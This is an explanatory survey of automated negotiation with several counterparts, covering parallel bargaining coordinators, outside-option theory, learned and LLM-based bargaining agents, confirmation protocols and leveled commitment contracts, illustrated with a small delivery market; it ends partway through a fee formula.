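# Automated negotiation with more than one counterpart: parallel bargaining, the contract net, English and Dutch auctions, and double auctions

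## What changes when there is more than one counterpart

Automated negotiation is negotiation in which software agents, acting for people or organisations, exchange offers until they reach a deal or give up. Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais (2009), in *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents*, give the example of a clothing manufacturer whose sales side wants 15,000 suits in two months and whose logistics side insists on four months. Both sides gain from some agreement, but each prefers a different one. Many games mix common and conflicting interests in this way, but bargaining differs, according to the lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining* (2005) from Tel Aviv University, because no agreement takes effect without the consent of every bargainer.

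An agent with several counterparts can deal with another if one refuses, so it doesn't depend entirely on one party's consent. Luo et al. (2003) argued that automation lets each agent deal with more parties, because software agents need not meet at one place and time, and that this should improve the likely outcome for both buyers and sellers. How much the outcome improves, and for whom, depends on the rules under which the parties negotiate.

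### Two parties and one price

Suppose four buyers in a small market each want one delivery job done, and they value it at 100, 85, 75 and 65. Four sellers can each do one job, at costs of 60, 70, 80 and 90. At first, only the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60 are present.

Those two figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The two can agree on any price from 60 to 100. The surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, here 40, and the price determines how they split it. At a price of 75 the buyer gains 25 and the seller 15, while a price of 80 splits the surplus evenly. Researchers usually score outcomes with a utility function, which assigns each one a number, typically between 0 and 1. For this buyer a natural choice is u(p) = (100 − p)/40, so a price of 60 scores 1, 80 scores 0.5, and 100 scores 0, the same as no deal. If the contract also covers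 delivery dates or penalties, the utility function must weigh those too.

The protocol is the public set of rules. Bartolini, Preist and Jennings (2005), in *A Software Framework for Automated Negotiation*, require it to specify what each party can do at any time, when the negotiation ends, and what form the agreement takes. A strategy is an agent's private way of choosing its moves within those rules. A marketplace operator controls the protocol but not the strategies, which belong to the agents' owners.

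The standard protocol for two parties is alternating offers. One agent proposes a price, and the other can accept it, reject it and propose another, or walk away. The turns continue until one agent accepts or leaves, or until a deadline passes, after which a deal is of no use. For example, the buyer offers 65 and the seller asks 95, then the buyer offers 72 and the seller asks 88, then 77 and 83, and finally the buyer offers 80 and the seller accepts. The agents' strategies determine how much each concedes, while the protocol determines only whose turn it is.

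In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed an idealised version with no deadline, which has an exact solution. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ, slightly below 1. Let x be the share of the surplus that the proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps 1 − δx. Solving x = 1 − δx gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 21 of the surplus of 40, so the price is about 79 if the buyer opens and 81 if the seller does. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first vanishes and the price approaches 80.

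This result rests on strong assumptions. Lopes and colleagues point out that most theoretical models suppose every agent knows the other agents' possible payoffs, which is not true in most realistic settings. Practical agents instead use rules of thumb to decide when to concede, and their designers have to test them extensively to find out how well the rules work.

### One-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many

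Cardinality is the number of parties on each side of a negotiation. *A classification scheme for negotiation in electronic commerce* (Lomuscio, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2003) identifies six groups of main parameters on which any automated negotiation depends and sorts existing models by them. Cardinality is one group, and the others concern the agents, the goods and their environment, events during the negotiation, information, and how the outcome allocates the goods. In a one-to-one negotiation, the buyer at 100 faces the seller at 60. In a one-to-many negotiation, the same buyer faces all four sellers, or a single seller faces all four buyers. In a many-to-many negotiation, all eight parties take part.

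Besides the number of parties on each side, it matters whether they compete for limited supplies. *Towards multi-agent electronic marketplaces*, by Kurbel and Loutchko, observes that an online shopper deals with many merchants at once, while a merchant with enough stock in effect negotiates with each shopper separately. Such a merchant may have thousands of customers, but a sale to one takes nothing from another. In an auction, customers compete for one merchant's goods, and in classified advertisements both sides compete for limited supplies. The delivery market is like classified advertisements, since each seller can do only one job and is unavailable to other buyers after agreeing with one.

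*A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (2025) defines one-to-many negotiation as several bilateral negotiations that one central agent conducts with different opponents, either at the same time or one after another. In a multilateral negotiation, the members of a group look together for one common deal. If three firms must agree on the site of a shared warehouse and one refuses, the others cannot simply replace it, whereas the buyer of a delivery can ignore a seller who refuses. Older papers often do not make this distinction clearly. Kurbel and Loutchko, for instance, call the shopper's position "multilateral". Everything below concerns bilateral deals, whether an agent wants one or several that have to fit together.

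### How a second seller moves the price

When the seller at 70 joins the seller at 60, the buyer at 100 could gain up to 30 by dealing with the newcomer, compared with 20 from an even split with the seller at 60. To keep the job, the seller at 60 must leave the buyer at least 30, so the price falls from 80 to 70. The newcomer earns nothing, but its presence shifts 10 from the seller at 60 to the buyer.

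The alternative deal is the buyer's outside option, the best result it can get elsewhere if the present negotiation fails. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle in *An outside option experiment*. Under this principle, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer who holds it would otherwise leave and take it. Watson formalizes the principle in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*. Let L be the surplus, z the gain a party would make without an outside option, and w the value of the option to that party. If w ≤ z, the option does not change the outcome. If w > z, the party gets exactly w and the other gets L − w.

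Economists had often done the sum differently. They treated the option as the payoff that a party receives when talks fail, gave each party that amount, and split the remainder evenly. For a buyer with an option worth 30, that means 30 plus half of the remaining 10, and a price of 65. The two methods disagree whenever an option exists, as these prices for the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60 show:

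| Cost of the rival seller | Buyer's option | Price under the outside option principle | Price if the parties split the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 65 |

Under the principle, the sellers at 80 and 90 give this buyer no bargaining power, because a threat to leave for a gain of 10 is not credible when staying brings 20. For the designer of a buying agent, the number of rival sellers therefore matters less than whether the best of them offers a better deal than the one already within reach.

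Laboratory evidence on human bargainers is mixed, and suggests that the principle gives a good first estimate of the price but not a reliable one. Binmore and colleagues found that it performed well against the conventional method. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of a sudden end and the identity of the first mover, and found that the data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, players' behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted a larger difference. In theory, a seller who does not know the buyer's value profits when the buyer has an outside option, because buyers with low values leave and those who remain can pay.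 Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, found the reverse ranking of sellers' profits in the laboratory.

The arithmetic above did not explain why the option should be worth 30 to the buyer. Alone with the seller at 70, the buyer would split their surplus evenly and gain only 15, which is less than the 20 on offer from the seller at 60. The option is worth 30 only because the seller at 70 also has a rival. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) shows this for one seller and two buyers, and with the roles swapped the argument fits the delivery market. In every round the buyer picks a seller, and chance decides which of the two proposes a price. Suppose that nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, and that delay barely reduces the gains from a deal. The seller at 70 then almost never wins the job, so it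 would accept any price a little above its cost, and the buyer's gain cannot fall below about 30. The gain cannot rise above 30 either, because the buyer would then have no reason ever to deal with the seller at 70, and without that threat the gain would drop back to 20. The price is therefore 70.

Abreu and Manea show that without the assumption about earlier rounds, every price from 60 to 80 is possible in equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Prices above 70 arise when the buyer is almost sure to return to the same seller after their talks fail, which weakens the competition. Prices below 70 arise when the seller at 60 fears that, if it refuses, the buyer will hold fruitless talks with the other seller before coming back. If the seller in each round is chosen at random instead of by the buyer, the price cannot exceed 75. In software, the designer decides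 how an agent chooses between sellers, and an agent that always returns to the seller who just refused it may lose some of its bargaining power.

Watson found a different exception, which arises when leaving also benefits the party left behind. Suppose the buyer's option is worth 15, which should not affect the price, and the seller at 60 has another customer waiting from whom it would immediately earn 24. If both expect the buyer to leave after any refusal, their alternatives total 39, so they are bargaining over only the remaining 1 of their 40. With δ = 0.95, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer gains 15.5 and pays 84.5, more than it would have paid with no option. In a many-to-many market, sellers normally do have other customers waiting.

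### What else extra counterparts bring

The price calculations capture the benefit of competition, but the buyer also gains information. If one seller quotes 72, the buyer can use that quote to decide what to demand from the next. In private talks only the buyer sees both quotes, so the sellers have reason to doubt any rival offer the buyer mentions, since they cannot check it.

Extra counterparts also create a risk of duplicate commitments. If the buyer offers 72 to two sellers and both accept, it must pay for two jobs when it needs only one. Under a protocol that makes every acceptance binding, the buyer can safely make only one such offer at a time, which loses much of the advantage of having several sellers.

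Negotiating with more counterparts also takes more messages. The sample run above took eight, so four such talks take 32. If each of four buyers talks to each of four sellers, the sixteen pairs exchange 128 messages to produce at most four deals. The number of possible offer combinations grows even faster. With ten possible prices in each of four talks, an agent has 10,000 combinations to consider in a single round.

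Counterparts may also leave. If the seller at 70 takes a job from someone else while the buyer is still haggling, the buyer's best alternative becomes the seller at 80, its option is worth 20 instead of 30, and the seller at 60 can hold out for 80 again. Other counterparts refuse to take part at all. Kurbel and Loutchko describe BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that compared CD prices across nine online retailers. A third of the merchants it contacted blocked its requests because they did not want to compete on price alone.

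Several mechanisms address these problems. In parallel bargaining, one agent runs and coordinates several bilateral talks at once. In the contract net, an agent announces a task and chooses among the bids it receives. In an English auction, bidders compete openly, and the reverse form, in which sellers bid, also brings this buyer to a price of about 70. In a Dutch auction, the price moves in the opposite direction until someone accepts it. When there are many parties on both sides, agents can form networks of private negotiations or send bids and asks to a double auction, which matches them either at set times or continuously.

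## Bargaining with several sellers at once for one good

In parallel bargaining, the buyer at 100 negotiates with all four sellers during the same few minutes and buys from one of them. Each bilateral negotiation is called a thread. If the threads ran independently, the buyer would only get several finished deals to choose from, so the agent also has a coordinator that sets targets for each thread based on what happens in the others.

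### One negotiator per seller, and a rule for stopping

Rahwan, Kowalczyk and Pham (2002), in *Intelligent Agents for Automated One-to-Many e-Commerce Negotiation*, proposed a design in which a separate sub-negotiator bargains with each seller. After every cycle of offers, the sub-negotiators report to a coordinator, which judges how well each has done and sends back new instructions. Each sub-negotiator treats the buyer's wishes as constraints, such as a price under 100 and delivery within a week, and searches for an offer that satisfies both these and the seller's requests. If another offer suits the buyer as well as the last one, it proposes that offer. Otherwise it lowers its demands by a fixed amount.

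The coordinator also needs a rule for when to stop, and Rahwan and colleagues proposed three. Suppose the seller at 80 is in a hurry and agrees to 84 in round three. The seller at 70 would come down to 78 by round seven, the seller at 60 to 76 by round eight, and the seller at 90 to 95 by round nine. Under the "desperate" rule, the buyer takes the first deal, closes the other threads and pays 84. Under the "patient" rule, it lets every thread finish and pays 76. Under the "optimized patient" rule, it also waits, but after each deal the coordinator tightens the constraints in the remaining threads so that none can agree to anything worse than the best deal so far. Once the buyer holds a deal at 84, the thread with the seller at 90 cannot succeed, and after the deal at 78, the seller at 60 has to go below 78.

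A lower ceiling can change the bids as well as the final choice. A thread that raises its bid steadily from 50 towards its ceiling over ten rounds will bid 75 in round five if the ceiling is 100, but only 67 if the ceiling is 84. Under the outside option principle, a deal at 84 with another seller would not get a lower price from a seller who would settle for 80 anyway. But that principle assumes that both sides know each other's figures, and a thread that bids by formula without knowing the seller's cost will still bid lower.

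Both patient rules depend on sellers honoring a deal while the buyer keeps shopping. Few sellers would do this without a confirmation step or a fee for backing out. Rahwan and colleagues tried their prototype on trades in personal computers, which shows that the architecture can run but not how much the buyer gains from each rule.

Because the coordinator is separate from the threads, a designer can also reuse agents built for one-to-one bargaining. In *Autonomous Bidding Coordinated Acceptance in One to Many Negotiations*, each thread is an ordinary bilateral agent that exchanges offers only with the coordinator and has no information about other sellers. The coordinator handles all contact with the sellers and decides which deal to accept.

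### Matching the strategy to the seller

A stopping rule does not settle how hard to bargain with each seller. Nguyen and Jennings (2004), in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, gave that decision to the coordinator. Its threads can use three strategies. A conceder moves quickly to its reservation value, a linear bargainer moves there at an even pace, and a tough one holds its position until the deadline is near and then drops fast. The coordinator assumes that every seller is one of two types, conceding or non-conceding, and chooses the strategy λ with the highest expected utility:

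EU(λ) = Σₐ PS(λ, a) × PO(λ, a) × P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the seller is of type a, PS(λ, a) is the probability of reaching a deal with that type using strategy λ, and PO(λ, a) is the average utility of those deals. The table shows an example calculation with invented figures.

| Buyer's strategy | Conceding seller (PS × PO) | Non-conceding seller (PS × PO) | EU if half of sellers concede | EU if 30% concede |
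|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
| Linear | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| Conceder | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.310 | 0.282 |

The buyer should be tough when there are equal numbers of each type of seller and concede when most sellers are stubborn. The coordinator picks a seller at random, makes this calculation for it, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats this with the next seller until every thread has a strategy.

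After a few rounds, the coordinator checks its guess about the seller's type against the seller's behaviour. It divides each improvement in the seller's offers, measured in the buyer's utility, by the previous improvement. If the ratio always exceeds a threshold, it classifies the seller as conceding. With a threshold of 0.8, a seller who asks 96, 92 and then 88 has a ratio of 1 and counts as conceding, while one who asks 96, 88 and then 86 has a ratio of 0.25 and does not. The coordinator then sets P(a) to 1 for the type it has settled on and picks the strategy again. When a thread reaches a deal, the coordinator sends the new reservation value to all the other threads and may change their strategies too.

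The classification test is crude because it compares successive concessions only with each other and ignores their absolute size. A seller who takes 50 cents off the price in every round passes, while one who cuts $20 and then $10 fails. The expected-utility formula also requires someone to supply both matrices before bargaining starts. Nguyen and Jennings suggest using past experience, a trusted third party or referrals to estimate the probabilities of the types, and assume equal probabilities where there is no information. But the matrices describe how particular strategies fare against particular kinds of seller, and a buyer entering an unfamiliar market has no record of that.

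### Predicting each seller's offers

In *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains* (2012), Williams, Robu and colleagues tried to avoid those matrices. Their buyer does not know the sellers' preferences or strategies. It bargains in real time over contracts with several terms, and any seller may leave after finding a deal elsewhere.

Each thread records how much utility each of its seller's offers would give the buyer. It then applies Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that extends a curve beyond the observed points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The result is a probability distribution over the utility of the seller's offer at each later moment until the deadline. The thread updates this forecast as offers arrive and passes it to the coordinator, which decides when to aim for a deal and how good it should be.

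The time comes first. For each future moment t, the coordinator computes

R(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(t) × mᵢ(t)

where n is the number of open threads, cᵢ(t) is the chance that seller i will still be negotiating at t, and mᵢ(t) is the mean utility that the thread expects from that seller's offer. The target time t* is the moment at which R(t) is highest. Suppose that two sellers behave alike. Their expected offers are worth 0.40 after one minute, 0.60 after two and 0.65 after three, and the chance that they are still there is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The products are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.47, so the buyer should aim for a deal after two minutes. Waiting a third minute would bring slightly better offers but too great a risk of losing the sellers. The formula takes an average across threads, and not the best of them, because it assumes that the buyer will take whichever deal comes first and that each thread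 is equally likely to supply it.

The coordinator then chooses the target utility u*. Let Pᵢ(u) be the chance that seller i would agree at time t* to a deal worth u to the buyer. If all threads share one target, the expected utility is

EU(u) = u × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − Pᵢ(u))]

The bracket is the chance that at least one seller agrees. In the delivery market, with utility running from 1 at a price of 60 to 0 at 100, suppose that the seller at 60 would accept 75 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.8. A buyer facing only this seller expects 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375 from aiming at 75 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from aiming at 80, so it aims at 80. Suppose the buyer also bargains with the seller at 70, who would accept 75 with probability 0.4 and 80 with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one accepts is then 0.76 at a price of 75 and 0.92 at 80. The expected utilities become 0.475 and 0.46, so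 the buyer aims at 75. This happens even if neither seller knows about the other. The buyer can aim for a lower price because the second seller reduces the risk of ending up with no deal.

The other variant, called multiple u*, gives each thread its own target. The coordinator must consider every set of sellers that might accept, weight each set by its probability, and average the targets within it. With seven sellers, there are 128 sets, and the search for the best targets covers seven variables instead of the one in the single-u* version.

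Each thread must then turn the pair (t*, u*) into offers. At time t its target utility is

u(t) = 1 − (1 − U_min) × (t/t_max)^(1/β)

where t_max is the deadline and U_min is the least the thread will ever accept. The parameter β bends the curve, and the thread picks the value that makes it pass through the target point:

β = log(t*/t_max) / log[(1 − u*)/(1 − U_min)]

With a deadline of three minutes, a target of 0.625 at two minutes and U_min = 0.5, β is about 1.41. The buyer's bid starts at 60 and rises to about 66 after half a minute, 69 after one minute and 75 after two. The thread therefore seeks a better deal than u* until t*. The coordinator keeps revising t* and u*, which changes the curve, but Williams and colleagues limit β to 2 so that the agent never concedes too fast. When a contract has many terms, the thread generates random packages until it finds one whose utility is within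 0.025 of its current target. If the target has fallen below the utility of the best package the seller has offered, the thread proposes that package back to the seller.

Williams and colleagues set U_min at 0.5 because, in the multi-issue negotiations they studied, an efficient deal should give each side at least that much. In a market where only price matters, the same floor can make a buyer miss a worthwhile deal. It would stop the buyer at 100 from bidding above 80. If the sellers at 60 and 70 had left, the buyer would fail to get a delivery that it values at 100 and could have bought for a little over 80.

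Williams and colleagues tested the buyer against seven finalists from the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, adapted so that they could confirm deals. The buyer negotiated with two to seven of them at once, in three scenarios with 15,625 to 390,625 possible contracts. The researchers made the two sides' preferences strictly opposed, because in most of the competition's own scenarios even a simple strategy easily reached a good deal. They ran 315 negotiations for each number of opponents, and made sellers leave at random so that on average one would remain at the three-minute deadline.

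Across these tests the strategy earned 20% to 48% more utility than an agent that picked a fixed threshold at random and made random offers above it. It beat a version of the Nguyen and Jennings strategy, extended to real time and several issues, by 13% to 26%. The margin grew with the number of opponents and was 37% in the largest scenario with seven opponents. The matrices for the older strategy came from bilateral runs between simple tough, linear and conceding agents, so it probably did worse partly because those agents bore little resemblance to the competition's finalists. The strategy would face the same kind of mismatch in practice.

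The single and multiple versions did not differ significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to computing time, because an agent that spends longer optimising sends fewer offers before the deadline.

The buyer's coordinator was given in advance the probability that sellers would leave, which a real agent would have to learn from repeated dealings. The formula for u* also treats the sellers as independent. If they are similar, then when one refuses a price the others will probably refuse it too, so the bracketed term overstates the chance of a deal and the buyer aims too high. Finally, the experiments modeled rival buyers only as a probability that sellers would leave, so they did not show what happens when several such agents compete for the same sellers.

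### Strategies learned from practice

In 2018 Alrayes, Kafalı and Stathis published CONAN, a hand-designed strategy for a buyer in an open market, where agents may enter or leave at any time. Under its protocol a buyer can ask a seller to reserve the good, keep negotiating with others, and later confirm or cancel. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) compared CONAN with the strategy of Williams and colleagues in a simulated market for a second-hand laptop, where only price was negotiated. When sellers conceded early and 60% of the possible price range allowed a deal, CONAN's deals had an average utility of 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the Williams strategy, and it reached a deal in 81% of negotiations, compared with 78%. When sellers copied the buyer's concessions, CONAN had an average utility of 0.25 and a success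 rate of 81%, compared with 0.22 and 73% for the Williams strategy.

These figures do not show that CONAN is better in general. The market involved bargaining only over price, so the other strategy could not use its ability to search among complex contracts. Bagga and colleagues also chose the market conditions that had produced the most deals in an earlier round of simulations, in which CONAN was the buyer.

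Bagga and colleagues used both strategies as teachers for an agent called ANEGMA. Its inputs are the number of sellers it is dealing with, the number of rival buyers, the negotiation's stage and best offer, the time left, and its own opening and reservation prices. One neural network chooses an action, such as accepting, asking for a reservation, leaving or making a counter-offer. If it chooses a counter-offer, a second network sets the price. ANEGMA first learned to imitate a teacher from 500 simulated runs. It then improved over another 500 by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

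ANEGMA has no separate coordinator, and its threads influence one another through the reward. The reward for a counter-offer is the offer's utility if it does not exceed any seller's current offer, and −1 if it exceeds all of them, so the agent learns not to bid above a price it could already have. The utility is multiplied by (t/t_end)^0.6, which is meant to discourage delay. As printed, however, this factor rises with time and so increases the reward for later deals.

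When the two sides' price ranges overlapped by 60% and sellers conceded early, ANEGMA started from CONAN's behaviour and raised average utility only from 0.27 to 0.29, a difference well within the spread of the results. It improved more on success rate and speed. It reached a deal in 87% of negotiations, compared with 81% for CONAN, and took 68 seconds on average rather than 173. When the price ranges overlapped completely, the success rate against these sellers did not improve. An agent that started from random behaviour with no teacher did far worse, with an average utility of −0.38, because it conceded past its own reservation price to get deals.

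Bagga and colleagues also tested agents against a kind of seller they had not trained with. A network that had only learned to imitate CONAN, using sellers who copied concessions, earned 0.16 against sellers who conceded early. ANEGMA earned 0.26, but only after 500 more simulations with the new sellers. ANEGMA therefore needs no prior description of its opponents, but it needs a lot of practice against them, and they have to keep the same strategy while it learns. It must also be able to observe how many rivals it has.

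### A language model with several customers

In all these systems the messages are prices or packages of terms. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained an agent whose decisions and messages come from a large language model (LLM) to bargain in ordinary sentences. Their setting reverses the delivery buyer's position. One seller has a single product and bargains in separate private conversations with three buyers, each with a secret budget. The seller may send each buyer at most three messages but only seven in all, so it cannot pursue every conversation to the end and has to work out early which buyer can pay most.

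Liu and colleagues made this hard to guess by requiring every buyer to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget. The seller's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price, up to a maximum of 1. It received 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule, mainly the one against offering to sell below cost. No part of the reward was specifically for comparing buyers.

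The model learned to do so in stages over 72 rounds of training. In the first twelve, it almost entirely stopped quoting prices below cost, which had ended a quarter of its early negotiations. It then closed more deals by concentrating on fewer buyers, at prices barely above cost. After round 30, it began to spread its early messages across the buyers, see who raised their bids, and return to the one who raised most. In one test run, it was selling a product that cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. It quoted the list price to all three buyers, and one raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted. Before training, it had talked to only one buyer for this product and sold at $19.00.

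Liu and colleagues compared the trained seller with twelve other models. Of the twelve, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning (since superseded) earned the highest reward. They then repeated the test with five buyers, nine messages, freely chosen opening bids and a different spread of budgets.

| Seller and test | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of the cost-to-list gap captured per deal | Deals made with the richest buyer | Average reward |
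|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained seller, three buyers | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% | 0.580 |
| GPT-5.1, three buyers | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 0.123 |
| Trained seller, five buyers | 70.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% | 0.540 |
| GPT-5.1, five buyers | 95.1% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 0.400 |

GPT-5.1 wrote to an average of 2.94 of the three buyers but made only 38.2% of its deals with the richest, little better than the one in three expected by chance. The seller therefore had to hold its price long enough for the buyers' budgets to become clear, as well as contact many of them.

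The narrower gap in the five-buyer test has two likely causes. First, when buyers chose their own opening bids, the richest buyer bid highest 63.7% of the time, so a seller could do fairly well by simply pursuing the highest opening bidder. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning wrote to only 1.11 buyers on average and made 69.1% of its deals with the richest, almost the same share as the trained seller. Second, the trained seller had learned in a market where one of the three buyers could always pay at least the list price. In the new test, budgets were spread evenly from 40% to 115% of that price, so in about a third of all groups of five, nobody could pay it. A seller used to holding out for the list price would lose some of those sales, and the trained seller left nearly three in ten negotiations without a deal.

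## Provisional deals, confirmation and the price of breaking a promise

Most of these strategies work better if the buyer can hold one deal while it looks for a better one, and whether it can do so depends on when an acceptance becomes binding. If an acceptance binds at once, the buyer risks paying for two deliveries. If it never binds, a seller who keeps a van free can lose the job at the last minute, and the buyer cannot count on the van.

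Early systems favoured the buyer. In their first models, Nguyen and Jennings let the buyer collect interim deals that bound only the sellers, then pick the best one at the buyer's deadline and decline the rest. They later called that protocol unrealistic.

### Accepting is not yet agreeing

The protocol that Williams and colleagues used for their coordinated buyer has five types of message. An offer proposes a complete contract. An accept message stops the exchange of offers in that thread but does not bind either side. The agent that made the accepted offer can then send a confirm message, which makes the deal binding. Until then, either side can withdraw by sending an end message. Afterwards, an agent can withdraw only by sending a decommit message and paying a fee.

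The buyer can now offer 72 to two sellers at once, and if both accept, it confirms one and ends the other thread. But if the buyer itself accepts 74 from one seller and then 73 from another before the first replies, both may confirm. Williams and colleagues therefore advise an agent not to accept any offer while it is waiting for a confirmation.

In their sample trace, agent *a* makes offers to *b* and *c*. Agent *b* accepts and *a* confirms, which makes the deal binding. Meanwhile *a* and *c* keep bargaining, and *c* accepts the fifth offer between them. Agent *a* confirms that deal and at the same moment decommits from *b*. In the delivery market, *b* could be the seller at 80, who agrees early to 84, and *c* the seller at 60, who later comes down to 74. After a fee of 4, the switch saves the buyer 6.

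The confirmation step can be abused because the agent that made the offer has the last word. Suppose the seller at 60 accepts 72, and the buyer delays its confirmation while it presses the seller at 70 to go down to 71. If the second seller agrees, the buyer ends the thread with the first; otherwise, it confirms at 72. The delay gives the buyer a free option and leaves the first seller with the risk. Williams and colleagues expect agents to confirm within a few seconds and rely on the waiting seller's freedom to leave, which does little to protect a seller with no other customer. *Time-bound negotiation framework for electronic commerce agents* makes the time limit explicit. Each message includes the period for which it commits its sender, and the parties can agree to extend it.

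### The same offer to everyone

When an unwanted acceptance carries no penalty, the buyer has no reason to withhold a low offer from any seller. An, Gatti and Lesser (2009), in *Extending Alternating-Offers Bargaining in One-to-Many and Many-to-Many Settings*, proved that the buyer then never does worse by offering every seller the same price. In their game, the buyer makes offers to all sellers in one move, all sellers make offers to the buyer in the next, and everyone knows everyone else's reservation price, deadline and impatience.

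Working backwards from the deadline gives the price. A deal takes three moves (offer, accept, confirm), so the last useful offer comes two moves before the end. Suppose that each move of delay multiplies gains by 0.9, and that the buyer opens at move 0 and also makes the last useful offer, at move 2. That offer is 60, the cheapest seller's cost, because the seller gains nothing by waiting. At move 1 the seller can ask 64, since a gain of 36 now is worth as much to the buyer as a gain of 40 one move later. At move 0 the buyer can therefore offer 63.6, since a gain of 3.6 now is worth as much to the seller as a gain of 4 one move later. A later deadline raises the price, but only up to a limit, because the seller whose cost is 70 would undercut any price above that. When the last useful offer comes at move 8 or later, the buyer opens at 69 and the cheapest seller accepts.

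An and colleagues show that the price always lies between the lowest and the second-lowest cost, here 60 and 70. When the buyer's value is far enough above those costs, as it is here, the outcome depends only on the buyer, the cheapest seller and the cost of the next cheapest, so the buyer's agent can ignore how patient the sellers at 80 and 90 are. But it must still know the cheapest seller's cost, which sellers in private talks have good reason to hide. An, Gatti and Lesser (2016), in *Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings*, extended the analysis to cases where one side is unsure of the other's reservation prices.

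With several buyers, the advice to quote every partner the same price still holds. If buyers who value the job at 100 and 85 face sellers with costs of 60, 70 and 80, the price lies between 70 and 80, because the buyers need the second seller but not the third. The 2009 formula is based on the number of parties on each side, so it suits markets in which every buyer values the job above every seller's cost. In the full delivery market only two trades are worth making, yet under the formula the buyer at 100 would offer 90 in a final round.

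### A fee for leaving

Confirmation prevents accidental double purchases, but a party may still want to leave a confirmed deal if its van breaks down or another customer offers more. One remedy is a contingency contract, which lists in advance the events that release the parties. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, object that the parties rarely know all such events, that the events can combine in many ways, and that a party may lie about an event that only it observes. Their leveled commitment contract instead lets either side leave at any time and for any reason by paying the other a fee set in the contract. The size of the fee determines how binding the contract is, from not at all when the fee is zero to fully when it is very high.

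In Sandholm and Lesser's model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before either knows what the rest of the market will offer. Each then learns its own best outside price but not the other's. In the main example, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller's anywhere from 0 to 110. No binding contract suits both, because the buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn 55. Sandholm and Lesser set a price of 52.5 and let either side back out for a fee, 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller.

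Considering only its own figures, the buyer would leave when its outside price fell below 26.25, and the seller when its outside price rose above 82.5. But if the other side leaves first, the party that stayed is free, pays nothing and collects a fee. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to break the contract, which is what Sandholm and Lesser mean by strategic breach. Suppose that both must decide at the same moment, and that both pay if both leave. Let q be the probability that the seller leaves and x the buyer's outside price. The buyer pays its fee for certain, but leaving changes its position only if the seller would have stayed, so it should leave only if

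(1 − q) × (52.5 − x) > 26.25

In equilibrium the seller leaves about 18% of the time, and the buyer's threshold drops from 26.25 to 20.50. By the same reasoning, the seller's threshold rises from 82.5 to 90.24.

This reluctance can waste a good deal of money. If the buyer finds an outside price of 24 and the seller finds one of 85, each would gain by paying its fee and leaving, but both stay. Their combined loss is 61, the difference between the two outside prices. On average, the contract still helps both sides. It lowers the buyer's expected cost from 50 to 44.94 and raises the seller's expected income from 55 to 59.81.

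Sandholm and Lesser also prove, more generally, that if the outside prices are bounded and there is some chance that one side's outside price will be better than the other side's average, then for any binding contract there is a leveled one that both sides prefer. The advantage can vanish if the seller has to let its outside offer lapse when it signs. If the buyer then backs out, the seller may lose more than the buyer saves, and no fee or price can make up for that. Sellers in parallel negotiations are often in this position. A seller with one van, for example, turns other customers away while it holds a deal.

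The order of decisions matters too. If the seller has to declare first, with the fees unchanged, it stays in the deal unless its outside price exceeds about 102.5. The buyer, deciding last, just compares prices. Sandholm and Lesser lean towards this sequential version because its equilibrium is always unique. But on a network with no trusted third party, each agent would try to declare last. To prevent this, both can send their decisions encrypted and release the keys only after both messages have arrived, which makes the decisions effectively simultaneous.

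Sandholm and Lesser mention a Mitsubishi electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan as an early user of such contracts. They also warn that agents can get stuck repeatedly leaving and re-signing the same deals, and suggest fees that rise with time.

### Deciding when to commit

These calculations require each party to know how likely the other's outside offers are. Nguyen and Jennings dropped that requirement and gave their buyer a commitment manager, which uses rules of thumb to decide when to take a deal and when to break one. The fee for breaking a deal at time t is

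fee(t) = U × [f₀ + (t − t_c)/(t_max − t_c) × (f_max − f₀)]

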